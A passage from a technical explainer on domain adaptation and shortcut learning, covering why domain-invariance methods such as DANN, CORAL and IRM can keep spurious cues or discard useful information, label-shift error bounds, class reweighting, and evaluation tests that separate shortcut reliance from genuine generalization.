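With true labels for both domains, class-conditional alignment correctly rejects $s$ and keeps the core cue in the running example. Among examples with $y=+1$, $s$ is $+1$ in 95% of cases in A but only 50% in B, while the core cue is $+1$ in 85% of cases in both domains.

In practice, the target labels are predictions. Suppose a classifier that follows $s$ makes them. Every target example it labels $+1$ then has $s=+1$, compared with 95% of the positive examples in A. The core cue is $+1$ in only half of those target examples, compared with 85% of the positive examples in A. The next table gives the accuracy of the best domain classifier within one class, when half the examples come from each domain.

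| Labels used for B | Using $s$ | Using $c$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| True labels | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| Predictions of the $s$ rule | 52.5% | 67.5% |

The wrong labels reverse the result. $s$ would still fail a strict equality requirement because of the remaining five-point difference, but a weighted penalty is much smaller for $s$ than for $c$, and $s$ also has the lower label loss. If the method also replaces the source labels with predictions, even the small difference disappears. Further rounds of labelling don't help, because a classifier that follows $s$ keeps producing the same labels.

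*Make the U in UDA Matter* (Yue, Zhang and Sun, 2023) illustrates both failures with handwritten digits. In the source domain, zeros tend to be dark and ones light, and in the target domain the colours are reversed. An alignment that matches dark source zeros with dark target ones satisfies the training objective. A source classifier also gives some target digits confident but wrong labels, so keeping only its confident predictions does not solve the problem.

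A better substitute for the missing labels is a known feature that already has the same distribution within each class in every domain. Wu and colleagues propose aligning the joint distribution of this feature and the new representation across domains. If $c$ is the known feature in the running example, $s$ fails this test because the two cues agree at different rates in A and B, while $c$ passes. The same difference in agreement rates forced marginal alignment to drop one cue, and joint alignment uses it to identify $s$ as the cue to drop. However, the developer first has to find $c$. Wu and colleagues do so by comparing several labelled source domains, which works only if the shortcut behaves differently in some of them.

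Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) show in an appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* that class-conditional alignment can reject a valid predictor even with true labels. They first consider marginal alignment under label shift, where positives make up half the source and 90% of the target. A classifier that is accurate in the source must then predict positive for half the target examples. They put its target accuracy at no more than 20%, but it can be as high as 60% if the classifier is right on all of those examples and on the 10% that are negative.

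Arjovsky and colleagues' second case concerns class-conditional alignment. The label is a fixed function of a discrete input, $F(X)$, flipped at random with probability $p$, and only the distribution of $X$ changes between domains. This is covariate shift, and a classifier that uses the whole input needs no correction. But the distribution of $X$ within each class changes. For instance, suppose $X$ is 0 or 1 and the label equals $X$ 90% of the time. If $X=1$ in half the source examples and 80% of the target examples, then $X=1$ in 90% of the positive source examples and 97% of the positive target examples. Class-conditional alignment requires these two percentages to match, so it rejects $X$ as a representation. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for almost every pair of input distributions, the method rejects every informative representation that supports an invariant predictor.

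This failure is the reverse of the one in the running example, where marginal alignment accepts a shortcut. It depends on a change in class frequency, from 50% to 74% positive in the numerical case. If the class frequencies had stayed the same, $F(X)$ would have passed the test, so the argument is weaker for balanced data than the phrase "almost every pair" suggests.

### Shortcuts that every training domain shares

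Invariance methods learn from differences between domains. Suppose the developer has labelled data from two source domains, and $s$ matches the label 95% of the time in both. The pair $(c,s)$ then has the same distribution in each, so a domain classifier performs at chance even when the representation contains both cues. Class-conditional alignment and CORAL have no difference to remove either. The average losses are equal, so the V-REx penalty is zero, and the best final layer is the same in both domains, as IRM requires. These methods all reduce to ordinary training, which gets 95% accuracy in the source domains and 50% in B.

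Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, prove a general version for methods such as IRM and V-REx, which look for features with a stable relation to the label. Let $h(X_{\text{sp}})$ be any function of the spurious features. If it predicts the label, and does so equally well in every training group $g$,

$$P(Y\mid h(X_{\text{sp}}),g)=P(Y\mid h(X_{\text{sp}}),g')\ne P(Y)\quad\text{for all } g,g',$$

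then the best solution under the invariance constraint uses $h(X_{\text{sp}})$ along with the core features. More domains help only if the shortcut's relation to the label varies among them. Ten hospitals that all use the same scanner for their sickest patients provide no more evidence against the scanner's marks than two would.

In the extreme case, there is only one training domain and no data from the target. The domain classifier can then reach zero loss by always predicting the same label, which makes the reversed gradient zero. The variance of the average loss across domains is also zero because there is only one domain, and the IRM penalty is already zero at the minimum of the ordinary training loss. Splitting the data at random doesn't create distinct domains, because the parts have the same distribution apart from sampling noise.

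A more useful division needs some information about the shortcut. One approach is to train an ordinary model and separate the examples that fit its shortcut from those that don't. Chen and colleagues show that this may expose only the strongest shortcut. Suppose domain A has a second shortcut, $t$, which matches the label 90% of the time and is independent of $s$ given the label. If the developer separates the examples where $s$ is right from those where it is wrong, $s$ matches the label always in one group and never in the other. But $t$ matches the label 90% of the time in both groups, so it passes the invariance test.

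If $s$ were right on every training example, the second group would be empty. Reweighting methods have the same limitation, and *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) notes that most of them require training examples in which the shortcut is absent or misleading.

A shared shortcut doesn't necessarily cause errors in a new domain. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a model with one invariant signal and one shortcut whose correlation with the label varies by domain. A positive average correlation in training pulls the classifier towards the shortcut, but the invariant signal may still determine its decisions. Even if the shortcut determines them instead, the classifier can work in one unseen domain and fail in another, depending on the shortcut's correlation with the label there.

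### Tests on data with a known shortcut

Early experiments on image benchmarks are consistent with these arguments, although their definitions of a domain vary. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) tested DANN on Waterbirds and CelebA with two definitions. The first divided examples by the shortcut's value, such as a land or water background. The second divided them by whether the shortcut matched the label, which separates the majority of examples from the minority. They inferred both divisions from an ordinary model's predictions and used class labels from both domains.

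| DANN domains | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Value of the shortcut | 37.4% | 87.6% | 28.1% | 94.6% |
| Majority or minority | 67.3% | 83.6% | 47.2% | 88.7% |

For comparison, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 62.6% and 47.7% for standard training. Published baselines on Waterbirds range from about 60% to 75%, so dividing the data into majority and minority groups made little clear difference. Using the shortcut's value hurt performance considerably.

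The first result arises because the background and the label predict each other, so removing information about the background, as the developer wants, also removes information about the label. If we divide domain A by the value of $s$, then $c$ is $+1$ in 81.5% of one part and 18.5% of the other. An invariant representation therefore has to discard $c$ as well as $s$. It can keep only whether the two cues agree, which carries no information about the label. Training with a moderate $\lambda$ produces a compromise between predicting the label and removing information about the domain. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that DANN failed because it aligned the domains without regard to class.

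When the domains are the majority and minority groups, each cue passes the test on its own, as in the original example. Which cue the classifier relies on then depends on the label loss, and so on how the training data is sampled. If the groups are sampled at their natural frequencies, $s$ is right 95% of the time and the classifier relies on it. If each batch contains equal numbers from both groups, $s$ is right only half the time and the classifier relies on $c$. That improvement would come from rebalancing the data, which a developer can do without an adversary.

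Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, ran a more recent test in the standard setting, with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They used three of the four groups in each dataset as the source and the remaining minority group as the target. On Waterbirds, the target data was the 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

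| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training on the source | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CDAN, which also gives the domain classifier the predicted class | 46.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| ATDOC, which trains on predicted target labels | 47.3% | 31.8% | 3.1% |

DANN lowered accuracy by about 12 points on both photographic datasets. As the running example would suggest, conditioning on predicted classes did not reliably help. Yue and colleagues designed a method for this problem that also uses clusters in the target data, and it reached 54.2% on Waterbirds but only 31.1% on CelebA. Kim and colleagues tuned each method using a few labelled target examples, so a lack of target labels for tuning cannot explain these results.

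In the same study, DANN helped when the domains were different collections of digit images with no planted shortcut. With 100 unlabelled target images per class, it raised accuracy from 59.6% to 66.0% in one transfer, from 63.4% to 82.0% in another and from 60.4% to 74.8% in a third. A faulty implementation is therefore unlikely to explain the losses on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Extreme label shift could also be a cause. Each target group contains a single class, and marginal alignment tries to make images of that class resemble a mixture of both classes. The small number of target images in Waterbirds could be another cause. Kim and colleagues' own method, which does not align the distributions, scored 87.3% on Waterbirds and 85.0% on CelebA, so the training data for those two datasets contained enough information to classify most of the target images. The method scored only 7.5% on the coloured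 digits.

DANN has also done poorly on data without a deliberately planted shortcut. Yue and colleagues list results for six real-world datasets, and DANN scored lower out of distribution than standard training on all six. The differences ranged from 0.2 points on satellite images to 15 on a dataset for estimating wealth. On tissue slides from a new hospital, DANN was 68.4% accurate, compared with 82.0% for standard training. These comparisons do not show why DANN did worse.

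### Invariance that holds only in training

A representation that is invariant across the training domains may not be invariant when an unseen target domain is included. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) tested both cases by using linear probes to predict the domain from each network's representation, first among the training domains and then with unseen domains included. They also checked whether a new final layer could separate the classes in the unseen domains.

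One dataset contained coloured handwritten digits in five domains. Each domain had its own randomly chosen colour for each digit, so colour predicted the label perfectly within a domain, but the colour code changed between domains. Every algorithm, including standard training, made the training domains indistinguishable, yet unseen domains remained easy to identify. The error rate on the unseen domains was usually above 80%.

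A network can pass the domain-invariance test by learning a list of the colours that stood for each digit in training. If it maps all the colours for each digit to the same representation, it makes no errors on the training data, and the representation is invariant across the training domains, even within each class. But the list doesn't include a new domain's colours. Alignment can't correct this because the colour rule already meets its objective.

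A new linear classifier could separate the digits within each unseen domain, so the representations still contained the information needed for the task. The errors therefore came from the final layer and from how the representations of different domains lined up. But the new classifier may have relied on colour, which also predicts the digit within an unseen domain, so its success does not show that the networks had learned shape.

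The one exception was an algorithm that penalised statistical dependence between the representation and the domain, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. With a penalty strength near 1, the representation became invariant across all domains, and the error on unseen ones fell to 9%, the same as in training. At a strength of 0.1, the error stayed above 70%, and at strengths far above 1, the representations collapsed. Galstyan and colleagues also prove that if a classifier makes no training errors and its representation is invariant within each class across both training and unseen domains, it makes no errors on the unseen ones. The exception fits this result, but a developer cannot check for this invariance using only the training domains.

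In experiments on tissue slides from different hospitals, invariance across the training hospitals extended to new ones but did not correlate with accuracy there. As training progressed, even standard networks became more invariant, while their representations of slides from new hospitals became less reliable for separating tumours from healthy tissue.

Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained only a final layer. The network's representation clearly revealed the hospital, yet its error on the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. This is another example of good transfer without domain invariance, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of invariance because the two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining.

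## When domain invariance removes useful information

Perfect alignment can rule out an accurate classifier even when the data contains no shortcut. If positives are more common in the source than in the target, a classifier that is accurate in both domains must label a larger share of source examples positive. Its predictions therefore carry information about the domain, which perfect alignment removes.

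### A limit set by class frequencies

Suppose that half the source examples are positive but only 10% of the target examples are. If the representation has exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses it flags the same share $q$ of each. Each mistake changes the flagged share by one example, so the error rate in a domain is at least the gap between the flagged share and the true share of positives:

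$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\;\ge\;|0.5-q|+|q-0.1|\;\ge\;0.40$$

No choice of $q$ avoids this. A classifier with no source errors flags 500 of every 1,000 target examples, although only 100 are positive, so at least 400 of the flags are false alarms. The 60% ceiling on target accuracy in Arjovsky and colleagues' label-shift example follows from the same arithmetic.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general result for two groups of people, which can stand for two domains. If a classifier flags both groups equally often, the two error rates sum to at least the difference in class frequency, and at least one of them is half that difference or more. They also cover approximate invariance. Let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of representations.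 With positive shares $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$,

$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\;\ge\;|\pi_A-\pi_B|-\mathrm{TV}$$

When half the examples come from each domain, the best possible domain classifier has an accuracy of $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. If that accuracy is 55%, $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0.10 and the errors must still sum to at least 0.30. The bound falls to zero only when the domain classifier's accuracy is 70%, which it could get by guessing "source" for every positive and "target" for every negative. A representation that supports perfect classification in both domains must therefore allow a domain classifier to reach at least 70%.

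Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on US census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. They trained a network to predict income, with an adversary trained to predict gender from the network's representation. The lower bound in the table is the difference between the two high-income rates, 0.197, minus the measured difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes.

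| Adversarial weight | Difference in share flagged | Lower bound on summed error | Measured summed error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the difference in flagging and added only 0.020 to the summed error. Raising the weight to 50 hardly changed the difference but added another 0.065 to the error. The bound does not account for this second increase, so the stronger adversary probably also removed information about income that was mostly unrelated to how often each group was flagged.

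### The Jensen–Shannon bound

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a similar limit with a different distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$, whose average is $M$, is

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. Its square root, $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$, obeys the triangle inequality. Write $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ for the label distributions in the two domains, and $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ for the distributions of the representation. The theorem requires the labels to differ between domains at least as much as the representations do, $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_A,Y_B)\ge d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_A,Z_B)$. Then

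$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_A,Y_B)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_A,Z_B)\big)^2$$

The proof has four steps, with $\hat Y$ for the distribution of predictions:

1. Predictions are computed from the representation, so they cannot differ more between domains than it does: $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat Y_A,\hat Y_B)\le d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_A,Z_B)$.
2. By the triangle inequality, $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_A,Y_B)$ is at most $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_A,\hat Y_A)+d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat Y_A,\hat Y_B)+d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat Y_B,Y_B)$.
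3. Lin's lemma states that $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ never exceeds total variation. Within one domain, the total variation between labels and predictions is the gap between the true and flagged shares, which is at most the error rate. Hence $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y,\hat Y)\le\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.
4. Together these give $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_A,Y_B)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_A,Z_B)\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_A}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_B}\le\sqrt{2(\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B)}$. The condition makes the left side non-negative, so squaring preserves the inequality.

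For 50% and 10% positives, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_A,Y_B)$ is 0.147. Under exact invariance, the theorem guarantees a summed error of at least 0.073, compared with 0.40 from the elementary argument. Most of this difference comes from Lin's lemma, because the same gap in class frequency is 0.40 in total variation but 0.147 in Jensen–Shannon divergence. Step 4 then halves the result to allow for the case where the two error rates are equal. The difference is proportionally larger for small gaps, because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. For 50% and 40% positives, the elementary bound is 0.10 and the theorem gives 0.004.

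Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three digit-image datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. Ordinary overtraining could produce this pattern, but the decline was stronger when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the source data, as the theory predicts.

When the class frequencies match, both bounds are zero, but the errors can still be large. In the running example, the classes are balanced, yet the errors of the aligned representation, which keeps only $s$, sum to at least 0.55.

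### Reweighting the classes

If label shift is the obstacle, we can correct for it before comparing the domains. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) propose weighting each source example of class $y$ by $w_y=p_B(y)/p_A(y)$ in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. If 50% of source examples and 10% of target examples are positive, source positives get a weight of 0.2 and source negatives 1.8. The domain classifier then compares the target with a weighted source that has the same mix of classes.

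The method assumes generalized label shift, meaning that the representation has the same distribution within each class in both domains. Whether this class-conditional alignment holds depends on both the data and the network. Ordinary label shift requires the raw inputs to have the same distribution within each class, which fails for photographs and drawings of the same objects, for example. When generalized label shift holds, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the highest error rate on any single class in the source domain.

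The true weights depend on target labels, but under the assumption the developer can recover them from predictions. Let $C$ be the table of joint frequencies of predicted and true classes in the source, and $\mu$ the frequencies of predicted classes in the target. Then $w=C^{-1}\mu$. For example, take a classifier that is 90% accurate on each class. It flags 18% of the target, and the weights solve

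$$0.45\,w_{+}+0.05\,w_{-}=0.18,\qquad 0.05\,w_{+}+0.45\,w_{-}=0.82$$

which gives 0.2 and 1.8. Inverting $C$ is unstable with limited data, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead search for the non-negative weights that fit best, and update them after every epoch.

The test of the method kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the digit classes. DANN reached 83.2% accuracy on the target, the version with estimated weights reached 92.5%, and the version with the true weights reached 94.5%. Nearly all the gain came from weighting the domain classifier's loss, since weighting only the label loss gave 84.5%. These figures somewhat overstate every method's accuracy because they are the best test accuracies seen during training.

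Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Domain Adaptation*, kept only 5% of the source examples of the digits 0 to 5. DANN's target accuracy fell from 90.7% to 34.5%, while their own method, which weights examples by their representation instead of their class, still scored 78.7%. On the full source data, adding the weights lowered that method's accuracy from 93.3% to 92.5%.

*A Label Proportions Estimation Technique for Adversarial Domain Adaptation in Text Classification* (Chen, Atkins and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar correction to text. It estimates the target's class frequencies during adversarial training and reports better classification under label shift. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark of adaptation methods under changing class frequencies, also covers a correction that uses no alignment. This method estimates the target frequencies and then rescales the source classifier's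 predictions.

The repair by Tachet des Combes and colleagues needs more than a change in class frequencies:

- Every target class must occur in the source, or its weight is undefined.
- The table $C$ must be invertible, which fails if the classifier responds to two classes in the same way.
- Matching the weighted source to the target guarantees generalized label shift only if each class occupies its own region of the representation, and the same region in both domains.

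Nobody can confirm the last condition without target labels, and a shortcut can violate it unnoticed. Suppose positives in domain B of the running example fall to 10%, while $s$ stays unrelated to the label there. A classifier that follows $s$ still flags half of B. The formula then gives both classes a weight of 1, indicating no label shift, and the method reduces to ordinary DANN.

### Inputs that alignment merges

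*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a different reason to object to invariance, which applies even when the classes are balanced. A non-invertible representation maps different inputs to the same vector, so no final layer can tell them apart. This is harmless in the source domain if the merged inputs share a label there, or if only one of them occurs, but their labels may differ in the target domain.

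In one example, inputs are points $(x_1,x_2)$ in a square centred on zero, and the label is positive when $x_2>0$. Source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and target points fill the other two. The representation is allowed to keep only one coordinate.

| Coordinate kept | Same distribution in both domains | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| $x_2$ | Yes | 0 | 0 |
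| $x_1$ | Yes | 0 | 1 |

In the source, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs, so either coordinate predicts the label perfectly. In the target, they have the same sign. Keeping only $x_1$ merges a source point in the lower right, whose label is negative, with a target point directly above it, whose true label is positive. The labelled source data and unlabelled target data fit keeping only $x_1$ and keeping only $x_2$ equally well.

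The example satisfies covariate shift, since the same input always has the same label. It also contains an invariant representation that works perfectly in both domains. Neither property is enough, because covariate shift in the inputs does not carry over to a representation $z=\phi(x)$:

$$p_B(y\mid z)=\frac{\sum_{x:\phi(x)=z}p(y\mid x)\,p_B(x)}{\sum_{x:\phi(x)=z}p_B(x)}$$

This is an average over the merged inputs, weighted by how common each is in B. The source average uses different weights, so the two can differ even though $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both domains.

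Johansson and colleagues also argue that invariance is often unnecessary. The support of a domain is the set of inputs that can occur in it. If the source's support covers the target's, and covariate shift holds, enough labelled source data determines the right answer for every target input, whatever the relative frequencies. They therefore propose a bound on the target loss $R_B$ that penalises missing support instead of unequal distributions:

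$$R_B\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_A[w(z)\,\ell]+M\,d_{\mathrm{supp}}+\eta$$

$\ell$ is the loss on a source example and $M$ is its maximum. The weight $w(z)$ is $p_B(z)/p_A(z)$ where the source density is above a chosen threshold, and 1 elsewhere. $d_{\mathrm{supp}}$ is the target's share of examples minus the source's share in the region where source examples are too rare, and $\eta$ is the extra target loss from mapping different inputs to the same representation. A developer can estimate everything except $\eta$. When the representation keeps only $x_1$, the source loss and $d_{\mathrm{supp}}$ are both zero, so $\eta$ accounts for the whole target error.

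An invertible representation makes $\eta$ zero but brings the source and target supports no closer together. If the source does not cover the target, the representation must merge some distinct inputs, and whether this is safe depends on whether the differences between those inputs affect the label.

### Removing digits from the target

Johansson and colleagues tested the support argument on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used the full dataset as the source and made the target by removing whole digit classes from it, a few more each time. Every remaining target image resembled labelled source images, so ordinary training should have worked well.

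DANN did steadily worse as more classes were missing from the target. The elementary argument explains this. If the target lacks the digits 0, 1 and 2, about 30% of the source still belongs to those classes, so a classifier that is perfect on the source and uses an exactly invariant representation must assign about 30% of the target to them. When the target images also had photographs as backgrounds, so that the source no longer covered them, DANN helped under small label shifts, but as the shift grew it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

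They then froze each representation and refitted the final layer on target labels. Accuracy was close to that of a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The representations had therefore kept most of the information needed to separate the target's digits, although the refitted layer also had fewer classes to separate. Alignment had mainly damaged the correspondence between the domains, so a final layer fitted to the source misclassified target digits. This result is consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to one final layer shared by both domains, not to a separate layer for each.

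### The error that training never measures

Both arguments concern the joint error $\beta$, the part of Ben-David and colleagues' bound that DANN leaves out. If the representation is exactly invariant and positives make up 50% of one domain and 10% of the other, any classifier on it has errors on the two domains that sum to at least 0.40, so $\beta$ is at least 0.40. In the square example, keeping only $x_1$ raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1, even though the source error and the divergence are both zero, the best possible result under the training objective.

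Bouvier and colleagues state the trade-off in general form. Let $\psi$ be a richer representation than $\phi$, in the sense that any classifier available on $\phi$ is also available on $\psi$. Then

$$\Delta(\phi)\le\Delta(\psi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\beta(\phi)\ge\beta(\psi)$$

Discarding information leaves fewer classifiers available. The divergence $\Delta$ is a maximum over these classifiers, so it can only fall or stay the same, while the joint error $\beta$ is a minimum over them, so it can only rise or stay the same. Discarding information lowers the bound when $\Delta$ falls by more than $\beta$ rises, but only the fall in $\Delta$ is observable. The joint error does not always rise. For example, removing a background unrelated to the label leaves it unchanged.

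Recent work still treats this problem as unsolved. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) says that adversarial alignment can impair transfer by distorting useful feature structure. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) replaces the divergence between input distributions with one between joint distributions of inputs and labels, but estimating this divergence for a target domain requires labels from that domain.

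### What a developer can check without target labels

A classifier can fail on the target domain even when its source accuracy and the domain classifier's accuracy both look ideal. In *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift*, Imani, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained DANN to tell pairs of digits apart, with MNIST as the source and another digit collection as the target. They reduced the number of source examples of one digit in each pair and averaged the results over all 45 pairs.

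| Share of one digit kept | Source accuracy, DANN | Domain classifier accuracy | Target accuracy, DANN | Target accuracy, no adaptation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 98.8% | 50.6% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
| 30% | 98.3% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 50.5% | 64.2% | 72.8% |
| 10% | 95.3% | 50.4% | 47.3% | 53.6% |

Most of the decline also occurred without adaptation, so the imbalance itself caused much of it, and DANN increased the decline by 5 to 9 points. To see what alignment had done, Imani and colleagues gave each target image the label of the nearest source image in the representation. With 10% of one digit kept, only 69.8% of these labels were correct, which suggests that DANN had placed many target images among source images of the wrong class. They needed target labels for this check, and they also tuned each method on 100 labelled target examples.

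If the target's class frequencies are known, perhaps from past records, we can also compare them with the frequencies of the classifier's predictions. If 10% of target examples are positive and the classifier labels 50% positive, at least 40% of its decisions are wrong. A match is little evidence that the classifier is accurate, since a classifier that follows $s$ in domain B labels the correct share positive but performs at chance.

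Unlabelled data can also refute generalized label shift. If the assumption holds, some reweighting of the source classes reproduces the target's distribution of representations. In the running example, this check has the same weakness as marginal alignment. It accepts $s$ alone but rejects the pair $(c,s)$, because changing the class weights does not change how often the cues agree.

Measuring $\beta$ or $\eta$ still requires target labels, but a few are enough to reveal a large failure. The accuracy on 100 randomly chosen target examples has a standard error of at most five percentage points, small enough to distinguish 47% from 95%.

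## Tests that distinguish a shortcut from genuine generalization

Testing a classifier on a hundred labelled examples from a new domain can show that it fails there, but not why. It may rely on a shortcut, or the new inputs may be harder to classify. These problems need different fixes, and no single test distinguishes them in every case.

### Holding out a whole source

A random split tests the classifier on the same sources it was trained on, where a shortcut still works. A stricter test is to train on some sources and evaluate on another. With several datasets, a developer can leave each one out in turn. Fomin used this procedure, called leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, for malicious prompts.

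A drop in accuracy on the held-out source shows that the classifier is fragile but does not identify the cause. Suppose worse equipment in a third domain lowers the agreement between $c$ and the label from 85% to 60%. A classifier that follows $c$ alone then loses 25 points without using any shortcut. The drop could also come from different class frequencies, different labelling standards, or kinds of input that never occurred in training.

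The pattern of a classifier's errors is more informative than their number. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), on fake-speech detectors, points out that a change of domain degrades any model, whereas reliance on a shortcut causes selective failures. In domain B, the $s$ rule is right on every example where $s$ matches the label and wrong on all others. In the domain with worse equipment, the $c$ rule is 60% accurate whether or not $s$ matches the label. The paper concludes that diagnosing a shortcut requires controlled interventions that change the suspected cue and preserve the evidence for the label.

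A held-out source can also be partly familiar to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that pretrained weights can leak information about a supposedly unseen domain, which the usual definition of domain generalization does not address. It also criticizes the definition for covering only a single test domain.

### Test sets that still reward the shortcut

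High accuracy on a held-out source is weak evidence if the shortcut works there too. Take a family of classifiers that follow $s$ on a random fraction $a$ of inputs and $c$ on the rest. In a test domain where $s$ matches the label with probability $q$ and $c$ still matches it 85% of the time, their accuracies are

$$\text{in A: } 0.85+0.10\,a,\qquad \text{in the test domain: } 0.85+(q-0.85)\,a$$

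If $q=0.9$, each point gained in A adds half a point in the test domain, so the classifier that relies most on the shortcut scores highest. If $q=0.5$, each point gained in A loses 3.5 points there. Relying on the shortcut lowers the test score only when $q$ is below 0.85, so weakening the correlation is not enough unless the shortcut becomes less reliable than the core cue.

Researchers call a strong positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shifted test set reliably measures reliance on spurious correlations. Under those conditions the strong positive relation should disappear, yet most leading benchmarks show it. These benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that the shortcuts learned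 in ordinary training are harmless, even though ordinary training often achieves the best out-of-distribution accuracy on them.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. Many training images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Images of treated patients from another hospital would probably show tubes too, so a network that relies on the tubes could pass a test there and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

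Models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can be positively correlated on a whole test set but negatively correlated on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested 1,800 models trained on four chest X-ray collections. On the 71,433 images of a fifth collection, the correlation was 0.86. They then searched for images that made the correlation as low as possible, and found 55,000 on which it was $-0.60$. In the CivilComments dataset, the correlation was negative on a subset containing about half of the out-of-distribution comments.

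A search of this kind could find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using some models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the negative correlation. The search does not identify the cue responsible.

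Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, compared test sets with measured shortcut reliance. Their models were all trained on one dataset, SQuAD, to answer questions by selecting a passage of text. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing the passage that shares the most words with the question, they split SQuAD's validation examples into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

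They then ranked the models by average reliance and by accuracy on each test set. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy and robustness to the shortcuts rank the models identically, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.70 for the in-distribution test set. For the out-of-distribution sets, it was 0.75 on NewsQA, 0.25 on SearchQA and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions. Choosing the most accurate model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one with 23% more reliance on shortcuts, so even a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked model is a robust one.

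One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on SearchQA instead, its average drop was 16.2%, compared with 3.2% for the same model trained on SQuAD. But shared shortcuts do not fully explain which test sets expose reliance. A model trained on TriviaQA had a drop of 15.3%, although TriviaQA was the best test set for exposing reliance.

When the shortcut cue is known, researchers can choose the test domain deliberately. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) uses coloured digits whose colour has a $+90\%$, $+80\%$ or $-90\%$ correlation with the label, depending on the domain. Standard methods kept high accuracy in the two positive domains but did poorly in the reversed one. Holding out a positive domain for testing would therefore have given a reassuring result. Adding a domain with a $+70\%$ correlation did not remove the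 accuracy gap, but adding one with a $-80\%$ correlation brought accuracy in the worst domain much closer to that in the others.

### Accuracy by group

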